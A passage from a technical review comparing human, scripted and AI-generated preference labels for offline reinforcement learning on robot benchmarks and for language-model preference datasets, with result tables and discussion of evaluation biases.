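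Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, also trained policies on both kinds of label. Their method, OPPO, turns each recording into a point in a learned space. It then searches for a target point that is close to the preferred recordings and far from the rejected ones, and trains a policy to act in the way the target describes. The main experiments used 50,000 scripted labels per dataset. A later experiment used Kim and colleagues' human labels, of which there are at most 500 per dataset. These are the normalised scores over three seeds:

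| Dataset | 50,000 scripted labels | At most 500 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | 108.0 ± 5.1 | 107.8 ± 1.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 93.1 ± 1.3 |
| walker-medium-expert | 105.0 ± 2.4 | 106.4 ± 1.1 |
| walker-medium-replay | 71.7 ± 4.4 | 74.9 ± 0.7 |

Policies trained on a few hundred human labels performed about as well as those trained on 50,000 scripted labels. Small numbers of scripted labels worked better on some datasets than on others. On hopper-medium-replay, the score fell from 88.9 to 60.4 with 1,000 scripted labels and was 68.5 with 500.

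Kang and colleagues report the two sets of results in separate tables and do not compare them. The human and scripted labels cover different pairs, so the choice of pairs may account for part of the difference. Kim and colleagues' labels come from experts who followed detailed rules, so the results may not extend to crowd workers.

### The Apple crowd study

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple, 2024) is the study with by far the most participants. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. They recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries, who gave about 280,000 judgements. Fifty people judged each pair of clips. They could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label.

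Training was online, so each policy kept producing new behaviour for people to compare. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds, one every 20,000 steps, and used 100 labelled pairs from each round to update the reward model. The last round was at 190,000 steps, and training continued to 500,000. They repeated the procedure with a scripted teacher, using ten seeds for each condition.

They also tested the first round separately. Both reward models learned from the same clips, and the policies then trained for another 20,000 steps. Each score below is a policy's reward divided by that of a policy trained directly on the task reward, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well.

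| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round test, identical pairs | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to 190,000 steps | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, 190,000–500,000 steps | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels led to better policies than scripted labels did after the first round, when the recorded behaviour was mostly random. The running scores are probably close to 1 because the policy trained on the task reward had not learned to run by then either. During the rest of the labelling period, the two kinds of label produced about equally good policies. After the last round, scripted labels led to better policies on all three tasks, with the largest difference on standing.

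In the first round, the crowd's majority label matched the scripted label on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The crowd labeled some pairs as ties, which the scripted teacher never did. If those ties were counted as mismatches, agreement on the pairs where the crowd had a preference was higher than these percentages.

The policies differed least on running, the task with the lowest label agreement. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that policies can perform similarly without strong label agreement. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, especially when one was too hard for every policy at that stage. Still, the conclusion fits the offline results, in which IQL reached similar average scores with crowd and scripted labels.

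The authors attribute the crowd's early advantage to the ties. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that allowing ties made a scripted teacher more useful on their harder walking task.

The team measured agreement between labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Human labels therefore did best, relative to scripted ones, when labellers agreed least.

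Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the goal, but also that rising agreement shows the comparisons getting easier. These interpretations of the results are hard to reconcile. People may have increasingly agreed on a standard that differs from the task reward. On the standing task, agreement was high for most pairs by the eighth round, yet the policy still earned only 61% of the reference reward.

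The team also tested whether pairs with high agreement make better training data. After the first round, they trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Keeping only the clearest labels lowered the score for standing and walking but made no reliable difference for running. This is probably because people agree most on obvious comparisons, which give the reward model little information about closer ones. Keeping only low-agreement pairs was worse still. Because there were only 173 usable pairs, 27 appeared in both selected groups, so the true difference between clear and unclear pairs may be larger than the table shows.

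The first-round results are the most relevant to offline training because both label sources covered the same pairs. The findings on agreement rates, ties and the failed attempt to filter labels should also apply to a fixed dataset, although the policies could still train in the simulator after the reward model had been fitted to the labels.

The late advantage of scripted labels is less likely to carry over to offline training. After the first round, each policy produced its own clips, so the two groups of policies differed in their data as well as their labels. The gap also opened after labelling had stopped, when the policies could develop behaviour that was absent from the reward models' training data. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the reward models trained on crowd labels scored this new behaviour less accurately. An offline algorithm limits such errors by keeping the policy close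 to the recorded actions.

### Ten labels per task

A more recent offline comparison appeared in 2026 in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Its method, VOTP, starts with only ten labelled pairs and uses them to label thousands more. The process has four steps:

1. A video model, trained on clips of everyday human activity, turns each clip into a list of numbers.
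2. An optimal transport algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets, matches unlabelled clips to the labelled clips they resemble.
3. Each unlabelled pair takes its label from the labelled pairs it matches. The program keeps only pairs with a strong enough match.
4. A reward model learns from the original and the new labels, and IQL trains the policy.

Suppose there is one labelled pair, in which A is better than B, and one unlabelled pair, C and D. Each labelled clip has a total weight of 0.5 to divide between C and D. A resembles C, so it gives 0.4 to C and 0.1 to D. B gives 0.1 to C and 0.4 to D. The score in favour of C is then

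$$2 \times (0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.30$$

The highest possible score is 0.5, so the normalised score is 0.6. In the simulated tasks, the program required a score between 0.15 and 0.45, depending on the task, so it would label C as better. The method produced 10,000 such pairs for each running-robot dataset and 50,000 for each robot-arm task.

On all but one dataset, the main experiments used scripted labels for the ten starting pairs. The researchers then repeated seven of the tests with human labels, using Kim and colleagues' labels for the running robots and recruiting four people with no background in robotics to label the robot arm data. The table shows normalised scores for the running robots and success rates in percent for the robot arm, over five seeds.

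| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 |
| walker-medium-replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 |
| walker-medium-expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 |
| Open a safe door | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 |
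| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The scripted results for the plate and the puck are identical, which suggests a copying error. The main results table gives the same averages but a standard deviation of 7.4 for the puck, so only the puck's standard deviation seems to be wrong. The human results for these two tasks also share a standard deviation.

One dataset, walker-medium-expert, accounts for most of the difference between the averages. Without it, the averages are 73.7 with scripted labels and 72.9 with human labels. On that dataset, the policy trained on human labels scored 90.8, lower than the 100.4 that plain copying scored in the same paper.

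The small number of labels is a more likely cause than a general problem with human judgement. An and colleagues used 100 human labels from the same source on this dataset and scored 109.8 with IQL and 108.6 with DPPO. When the labels for 10,000 pairs are derived from only ten human labels, each of the ten can influence a large share of the pairs, so an unusual or mistaken choice can do far more harm than in a larger set.

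The average also leaves out hopper-medium-replay, a dataset on which human labels did better. According to a footnote, scripted labels, even in large quantities, were ineffective on it with every preference method the researchers tried. They therefore used human labels for that dataset in their main experiments, where VOTP scored 91.1. The table omits the dataset because there is no scripted result to compare.

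### Conflicting results on one hopper dataset

Other studies did get useful policies from scripted labels on hopper-medium-replay, but their results varied widely. The table gives normalised scores from the two studies that report results for both human and scripted labels.

| Study and method | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, IQL, small network | 70.1 | 87.1 |
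| Yuan and colleagues, IQL, transformer | 64.4 (probably about 59) | 22.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CQL, small network | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CQL, transformer | 2.1 | 53.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, TD3BC, small network | 44.4 | 25.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, TD3BC, transformer | 24.4 | 41.4 |
| Kang and colleagues, OPPO, 500 scripted labels | 68.5 | 93.1 |

Policies trained on human labels score higher in four rows, and those trained on scripted labels score higher in three. With human labels alone, scores range from 1.8 to 93.1. A study that used only one of these methods could have reported a large advantage for either source, depending on the method.

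Human labels may have a real advantage on this dataset with some methods. Much of the dataset records a hopper that is still learning, so it probably contains many falls. The task reward includes a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus is the same at every step, so it cancels out when segments of equal length are compared. Labellers who follow a rule to prefer steady landings can still train the reward model to score staying upright more highly. None of these studies tested this explanation, and it does not account for the rows in which scripted labels did better.

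### Why the test favours scripted labels

In most of these comparisons, the researchers scored both policies by the task reward, which is also the source of the scripted labels. The policy trained on human labels was therefore scored by a different standard from the one it learned from, while the policy trained on scripted labels was scored by the same one.

Suppose a walker trained on scripted labels lurches forward quickly and gets a normalised score of 100, while one trained on human labels walks upright at a slightly lower speed and scores 92. Yuan and colleagues told their workers to prefer normal walking to unsteady walking, even if the unsteady robot travelled farther. By that rule, the human labels produced the better policy, even though its score is eight points lower.

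A policy trained on human labels may score lower on the task reward because the labels were careless or inconsistent, or because people preferred behaviour that the reward doesn't favour. The score alone doesn't show which. The gap on standing in the Apple study, for example, could mean that people missed small differences between good attempts, or that they wanted a different posture from the one the reward favours.

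This test favours scripted labels, so the evidence for human labels is stronger when they match or beat scripted ones on it. The results with IQL and OPPO are encouraging for that reason. They don't show that what people want is the same as the task reward, since the labellers' instructions often followed the reward closely. The test's bias is probably small on tasks with such instructions, and larger where people judged by their own standards.

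Yuan and colleagues list evaluation by predefined rewards among the open challenges for their benchmark and point out that such rewards may not exist in real applications.

Success rates reduce the bias toward scripted labels because they measure whether the policy completed the task, not how much reward it collected. On VOTP's four robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 67.6% with scripted labels and 67.2% with human labels. On its three running-robot datasets, where the test is the task reward, policies scored 93.4 with scripted labels and 86.5 with human labels. In driving, which was also tested by success rate, policies did better with crowd labels. The bias would produce this pattern, but most of it comes from one running-robot dataset, walker-medium-expert, and one driving task, the left turn.

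A more direct test would show people recordings of the finished policies, without revealing which labels had produced them, and ask which behaviour they prefer. None of the five studies compared its human-label and scripted-label control policies in this way. Yuan and colleagues did run a small blind test on a policy trained to vary how human its walk looked. They recorded it at three settings and asked five people to pick the most and least human-like walk. All five picked the intended clip as the most human-like, and four did so for the least. The task reward has no term for how human a walk looks, so it could not have measured this.

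## When the offline dataset matters more than the labels

Human and scripted labels may also lead to equal scores because the labels hardly matter. On some offline datasets, an algorithm learns a good policy even when every reward is zero, so a comparison on such data can't distinguish good labels from bad ones.

### Replacing the reward with a constant

Shin and colleagues looked for this problem in 17 D4RL datasets. They trained policies on each dataset under three conditions: with the task reward, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. They then scored all the policies by the task reward. Their main test used AWR, with three seeds per condition.

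Two of the datasets, hopper-medium-replay and maze2d-umaze, gave opposite results. In maze2d-umaze, a ball has to reach a fixed point in a small maze, but the recordings show it travelling between random points.

| Dataset | Task reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |

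On the hopper data, a constant reward produced a slightly better policy than the task reward did. In the maze, the constant reward cut the score almost to the level of random movement.

Shin and colleagues express the loss as a degradation percentage:

$$\text{degradation} = 100\% \times \frac{\max\big(G - \max(A, Z, R),\ 0\big)}{G - \min(A, Z, R)}$$

G, A and Z are the scores with the task reward, the average reward and zero reward, and R is the score of a random policy. For the hopper, the best alternative (1,127.4) scores higher than the task reward, so the degradation is 0%. For the maze, it is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or about 87%. The team set a 20% threshold for using a dataset to compare ways of learning a reward.

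A constant reward still carries some information about the hopper, because it adds up to more over a long run than over one that ends early in a fall. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a state 20 steps before a fall is worth about 18, and a state 200 steps before a fall is worth about 87. AWR therefore gives more weight to actions that kept the robot upright. Zero rewards remove this information, so AWR simply copies the dataset's actions, but the resulting policy still earned 91% as much as the one trained with the task reward.

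### Why wrong rewards can work

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested five offline algorithms, including IQL and CQL, with three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the task reward with its sign reversed. The reversed reward is worse than uninformative because it penalises what the benchmark's designers wanted.

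Their explanation starts from the penalty that cautious offline algorithms put on actions outside the recordings. To avoid the penalty over a whole run, a policy has to stay out of situations where every available action leads outside the recordings. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". In their formal version, a cautious algorithm in effect solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_c \le 0$$

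Here r̃ is the reward in the dataset, whether or not it is correct, and V is the expected return from the start of a run. The cost c is 0 for state-action pairs in the dataset and 1 for all others, so the constraint requires the policy to stay within the pairs in the dataset.

Suppose the recordings contain two actions taken in the same state of the hopper. After the first, the recording continues for 500 steps. After the second, it ends after 10 steps because the robot fell. Every reward is zero, and the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to anything beyond the recording. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth −200 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or −1.3, and the second is worth −200 × 0.99¹⁰, or −181. The algorithm therefore chooses the first action, although the rewards don't penalize falling. Even with a reward of −1 for every step, the first action has the higher value, −101 compared with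 −190. An algorithm that only copied the data would take each action as often as it occurs there.

Li and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a wrong reward can come close to the best possible policy if three conditions hold. The dataset must include everything the best policy would do. The algorithm must be cautious enough to do well even if rewards outside the dataset were very low. The dataset must also have a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that stays within it and nearly maximises the wrong reward also nearly maximises the true reward.

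Recordings of a perfect expert meet the last condition because an agent can stay within the data only by acting like the expert. Poor recordings can also meet it if bad runs end early, as they do for the hopper. Varied recordings are less likely to meet it because an agent can stay within the data while acting either well or badly.

The results mostly follow this pattern. The table shows averages over ten seeds, given as normalised scores for the robots and percentage success rates for a robot arm that inserts a peg. ATAC is one of the algorithms that the proof covers, while IQL has no explicit penalty for leaving the data.

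| Dataset and algorithm | Task reward | Zero | Random numbers | Negated | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| half-cheetah-medium-expert, ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| half-cheetah-medium-replay, IQL | 43.7 | 36.1 | 35.3 | 18.1 | 35.9 |
| half-cheetah-expert, IQL | 96.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
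| Peg insertion, IQL | 60 | 61 | 34 | 11 | 58 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards did better than the task reward and far better than copying. The reward mattered more on hopper-medium-replay, where the recorded behaviour is more varied. It also mattered on half-cheetah-medium-expert, where every run lasts 1,000 steps, so a run's length doesn't indicate its quality.

The hopper and walker results need some care because, when training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the steps at which these robots fell. Otherwise, falling would have counted as recorded behaviour. The removal made little difference to ATAC on the two hopper datasets in the table, but it cut IQL's score on hopper-medium-replay from 61.0 to 6.1 even with the task reward. IQL's scores of 1.5 to 16.5 there with wrong rewards are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the rewards. The team also tuned the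 algorithms separately for each reward and kept the settings that scored best by the task reward, which slightly helped the policies trained on wrong rewards.

### What equal scores can show

ATAC scored 84.8 on hopper-medium with the task reward and 91.5 with the negated reward. A labeller who got every comparison wrong would train the reward model towards something like the negated reward, and the resulting policy could do as well as one trained on perfect labels. So equal scores for human and scripted labels on such a dataset do not show that the labels are equally good.

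This changes how much weight some earlier results deserve. When Rajaram and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels for walker2d-medium-expert, their score of about 110 hardly changed. On the same task, Li and colleagues got 106.2 from IQL with zero rewards and 103.0 from copying the recordings, so the recordings probably account for most of the stability of Rajaram and colleagues' score. Kang and colleagues' scores of 105 to 106 with the two kinds of label are also close to the score from copying.

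Some D4RL comparisons are still informative despite this problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, copying scored 52 and IQL with the task reward scored 74, averaged over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for the three running robots. In Yuan and colleagues' study, IQL with the small network scored about 73 with either crowd or scripted labels, so the policy probably learned something from both kinds of label that it would have missed by copying. However, the two studies used different code. Four of the nine datasets also account for 80% of the gap between copying and the task reward, so equal scores on the other five are much weaker evidence.

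Researchers can check for the problem by adding a run with a constant reward, as Venkataraman and colleagues did in their test of AI labels. On two of their three drawer datasets, the constant reward did about as well as the labels.

Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings are biased against what a user wants, even the right reward may not lead to the right behaviour. Relabelling the same recordings would not easily correct this.

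### When a bad reward does harm

A misleading reward can hurt performance even on a dataset where a constant reward works well. In the peg task, IQL succeeded 61% of the time with zero rewards, slightly more than with the task reward, but only 11% of the time with negated rewards. On half-cheetah-medium-replay, zero rewards lowered IQL's score by about 8 points and negated rewards lowered it by about 26. Neither task involves the removed falls, so these are cleaner examples than the hopper ones. A comparison on the peg data could detect misleading labels, but it could not distinguish perfect labels from ones that carry no information.

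The choice of algorithm also matters. ATAC succeeded in 92% of peg trials with negated rewards and 82% with the task reward.

Learned rewards can do similar damage. Shin and colleagues trained CQL on a hopper dataset with rewards learned from scripted labels. The policies scored 18 to 42 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the task reward. Policies trained with AWR instead scored 69 to 91. After ten rounds of labelling, the hopper reward models ranked at least 92% of held-out pairs correctly, so high accuracy on comparisons did not guarantee a good policy.

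In Yuan and colleagues' study, CQL trained with scripted labels scored 2.1 on hopper-medium-replay. In Shin and colleagues' study, CQL trained with the average reward earned a return of 1,970 on the same dataset, a normalised score of about 61. The two teams used different code and settings, which may explain part of the gap.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, attribute such failures to over-optimisation, in which the algorithm finds behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, overestimates its value and trains a worse policy. Their method trains several value estimates and lowers the discount factor at steps where the estimates disagree most, so that errors in predicted future rewards have less influence there.

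### Which datasets can test labels

The 0% result for hopper-medium-replay depends on using AWR. AWR's score of 1,046 with the task reward is only about 33 on the normalised scale, while IQL reached 61 and ATAC 101.5 in Li and colleagues' tests. AWR made little use of the task reward, so replacing that reward could not lower its score much. When Shin and colleagues repeated their test with CQL, it returned 2,484 with the task reward, 1,970 with the average reward and 564 with zero reward.

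The repeat tests divide by the size of the task-reward score, so their percentages are hard to compare with those for AWR. The table therefore uses the main formula for both algorithms. The last column shows how many points IQL with the task reward gained over copying in Li and colleagues' tests. A dash means the study did not include the dataset.

| Dataset | Degradation, AWR | Degradation, CQL | IQL's gain over copying |
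|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87% | 75% | – |
| maze2d-medium | 86% | 71% | – |
| Traffic merging, random | 58% | 37% | – |
| half-cheetah-random | 20% | 96% | 17 |
| half-cheetah-medium | 3% | 7% | 8 |
| half-cheetah-medium-replay | 5% | 73% | 8 |
| half-cheetah-medium-expert | 11% | 0% | 27 |
| hopper-medium | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 0% | 21% | 34 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 1% | 0% | 56 |
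| walker-medium | – | – | 10 |
| walker-medium-replay | – | – | 38 |
| walker-medium-expert | – | – | 8 |

The mazes and the traffic task clearly pass with both algorithms. Half-cheetah-random barely reaches the threshold with AWR. Hopper-medium and the expert-only datasets, which the table omits, fail on every measure.

The two other medium-replay datasets tested with both algorithms pass with CQL and fail with AWR. A large gain over copying the data also does not show that the result depends heavily on the reward. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL scored 109.2 with the task reward and still scored 94.5 with the negated reward.

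Shin and colleagues also kept one kitchen dataset, kitchen-complete, which had a published degradation of 25%. Its degradation fell below the threshold with each of the three other algorithms they tried, and the two other kitchen datasets fell below it with all four. Neither study tested AntMaze or the robot hand, although research on preference labels commonly uses both.

A 0% result can also mean that the algorithm failed. With BEAR, another offline algorithm, the policy trained on the task reward scored 18.6 on maze2d-medium, worse than random movement, which scored 44.8. Researchers should therefore run the test with the algorithm they plan to use and check that it can learn the task.

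Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, responded to both studies by recording new datasets on which wrong rewards should not produce good policies. Some come from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. With the task reward, IQL closed a box in 93% of trials and pressed a button from above in 88%. With an ordinary reward model trained on 500 scripted labels, both rates were about 10%. Their method sorts clips into ranked lists, so each answer also shows how a clip compares with others in the list. With the same number of labels, it reached 52% on the box and 67% on the button. These differences are much easier to detect than the few points that separate methods on hopper-medium.

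*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses these datasets, because policies can't learn the tasks in them from random or constant rewards, but its labels come from a scripted teacher. Choi and colleagues tested human labels on another dataset, for a button-pressing task, where one author gave 200 labels for each method. The ordinary method succeeded in 38% of trials and the best version of their own method in 91%. They report no results with scripted labels for that dataset, so the test compares learning methods but not label sources.

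Data from Meta-World can still have this problem. Li and colleagues recorded their peg data from Meta-World, and zero rewards did no harm there. They had marked the end of each successful run as a final state, which gives the algorithm information about success. They point out that data from the original environment generally lacks this bias, because successful and failed runs all last 500 steps.

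### Tasks that depend on the labels

Shin and colleagues also built tasks in which the recordings alone could not show what a labeller wanted, such as the counter-clockwise orbit described at the start. They used the same open-maze recordings to teach clockwise orbits, a preference for the top of the maze, and paths shaped like a 2 and a Z.

In another task, the ball had to reach its goal without entering a region in the middle of the maze. After 25 comparisons, the policy took a longer route around the region.

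A third task used a cart with a pole attached. The team recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, each 200 steps long, and let the pole swing below the track instead of ending the run when it fell. They then trained three policies on these recordings, one to balance the pole and two to spin it in opposite directions. The table shows the average number of steps per run on which each behaviour occurred.

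| Behaviour | In the recordings | In the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

This design avoids the main weakness of the hopper data. No run ends early, so a run's length doesn't indicate its quality. No single policy trained on constant rewards could be good at spinning the pole in both directions, so success in both has to come from the labels.

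In a small pilot study, six people tried to teach two of the maze tasks. All six succeeded in teaching the orbit. The other task was to reach a goal in maze2d-medium. Each person compared 100 pairs of clips for it, and the researchers trained policies on 15 of those labels at a time. When they chose the labels at random, the policies scored between 116 and 123. Policies trained on the task reward scored 134.6, and those trained on a constant reward scored at most 34.5.

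The pilot also allows a rough comparison of label sources on a dataset where labels clearly matter. When an algorithm chose 15 pairs on which the reward models disagreed, labels from the six people's combined pool led to a score of 122.6, or about 87 on the scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the task reward. Scripted labels scored 86 with the same selection method and about the same number of labels. However, the two tests drew on different pools of pairs, and people's preferences have little room to differ when the task is to reach a goal in a maze.

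## Human-labelled and AI-labelled datasets for language models

In language-model training, too, the recorded prompts and responses can matter more than the labels. Datasets with different label sources usually also differ in their prompts and in the models that generated the responses, so comparing models trained on them rarely isolates the effect of the labels.

### Building a dataset

Researchers collect prompts, generate several responses to each, have a judge compare the responses, and filter the results. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used an AI judge to build the dataset of that name:

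1. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.
2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4.
3. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason.
4. The average of the four scores decides each pair. A response with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 5 averages 4.5 and beats one with 4, 4, 3 and 4, which averages 3.75.

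In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five human annotators independently compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but not use language models.

The filter then discards any pair that an annotator marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it keeps the three labels that are closest together, drops the pair if even these differ by more than 2, and otherwise rounds their average. Suppose five annotators answer −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The filter keeps −2, −2 and −1, so the final label is −2, which doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the other response. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but this score covers only the labels that remained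 after filtering.

It also matters which model wrote the responses. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends collecting labels on responses from the model in training or a close relative, because each model has its own writing patterns. The project that produced HH-RLHF, the best-known human-labelled dataset, worked this way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project updated its models about once a week with fresh human labels. A model trained on HH-RLHF today learns from judgements of responses that other models wrote in 2022.

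### How an AI judge compares two responses

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical method for labelling preferences with a language model as the judge. The judge receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the prompt and the two responses. The request ends with text such as "Preferred Response=", and a program reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing consistently brought its labels closer to human ones. Detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

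**Answer order.** Models that judge text can have the same position bias as the image judges described earlier. Lee and colleagues found it mainly in smaller models. To counter it, they query the judge on each pair in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first but 0.4 when A comes second, the label becomes (0.55, 0.45), a much weaker preference than the first query suggested.

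Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, queried their judge about each pair 32 times in random order and took the majority answer. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority. The labels were therefore stable, but they could still be wrong where the judge repeated the same mistake.

AI judges tend to prefer longer responses, which can change the result of a comparison. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3, a small model, on two datasets and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. Its win rate was 38.4% when trained on UltraFeedback prompts and 36.6% when trained on pairs from real chats. Correcting for length reversed the order, to 32.5% for UltraFeedback and 34.9% for the chats. The order also reversed for LLaMA 3.

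Reward models trained on human labels can also learn to favour longer responses. Wang and colleagues tested one trained on the English part of their human-labelled data. It scored the correct response above the incorrect one 84.6% of the time when both were short, but 59.8% of the time when the incorrect response was longer. For a reward model trained on the multilingual part, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

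Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. This bias could affect the scores in UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 wrote some of the responses that it scored.

Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the same book, gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule is useful for planning, but the results on length show that human labels can also have a large bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to correct for the bias in AI labels.

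### The main datasets

The table lists widely used datasets and some of the larger recent ones.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Size | Date | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 160,800 training pairs | April 2022 | Testing ways to choose pairs, 2026 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | October 2023 | Baseline for new AI-labelled datasets, 2026 |
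| MultiPref | Two experts and two crowd workers per pair | 10,461 pairs | 2024 | Learning how strong a preference is, 2025 |
| WildFeedback | GPT-4, working from users' comments in chats | 20,281 pairs | August 2024 | Training on complaints from real users |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 6,400 people, many of them specialists | 40,476 pairs | March 2025 | Human data in a cost comparison, 2026 |
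| OLMo 2 preference mix | AI models, through several pipelines | About 378,000 pairs | March 2025 | Training the open model OLMo 2 |
| Banerjee and colleagues' two datasets | Qwen-3-32B | About 105,000 and 110,000 pairs | November 2026 | AI data in the same cost comparison |

Reported dataset sizes vary between papers because researchers use different subsets. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives 160,800 for HH-RLHF, while Cui and colleagues list 118,263 pairs for its helpfulness part alone. Many projects use a cleaned version of UltraFeedback with about 61,000 prompts. Shi and colleagues say that researchers commonly keep only the prompts and generate new responses, because the original responses came from now-outdated models.

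MultiPref is unusual in keeping four separate human labels for every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the labels came from a pool of 227 people, and that those described as "experts" have a graduate degree in the relevant field. About 26% of the labels are ties.

Later papers can misstate the source of a dataset's labels. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes UltraFeedback as a collection of human comparisons, although GPT-4 supplied its labels.

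### Changing only the labels

The clearest comparison of human and AI labels is still the one by Lee and colleagues from 2023. They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, relabel the pairs in existing human-labelled datasets, including HH-RLHF and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small language model. Both sets of labels covered the same prompts and responses, with the same number of pairs.

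People then judged the results without seeing any AI scores. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked responses from the different models. For harmless dialogue, they rated each response separately.

| What people judged | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

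Neither of the first two differences was statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Training on either kind of label made responses longer, which may have influenced the raters, but both models still beat the starting model after a correction for length.

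The 12-point advantage in harmlessness shows that AI labels were at least as good as crowd labels at teaching a model to avoid responses that people consider harmful. It doesn't show which model handled risky questions better, because a model that refused every request would probably get a nearly perfect harmless rate.

The judge was much larger than the model being trained, so some of the benefit might have come from the judge's greater ability. Lee and colleagues tested this for summaries by using a judge the same size as the trained model. People still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, close to the 71% with the large judge.

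This training was only partly offline. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested fully offline training on HH-RLHF, replacing the original labels with those from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. In a small human evaluation, the model trained with DPO on probe labels did worse than one trained on the original human labels, but clearly better than one trained on random labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the model trained on probe labels beat both. As on the hopper data, the better label source depended on the training method.

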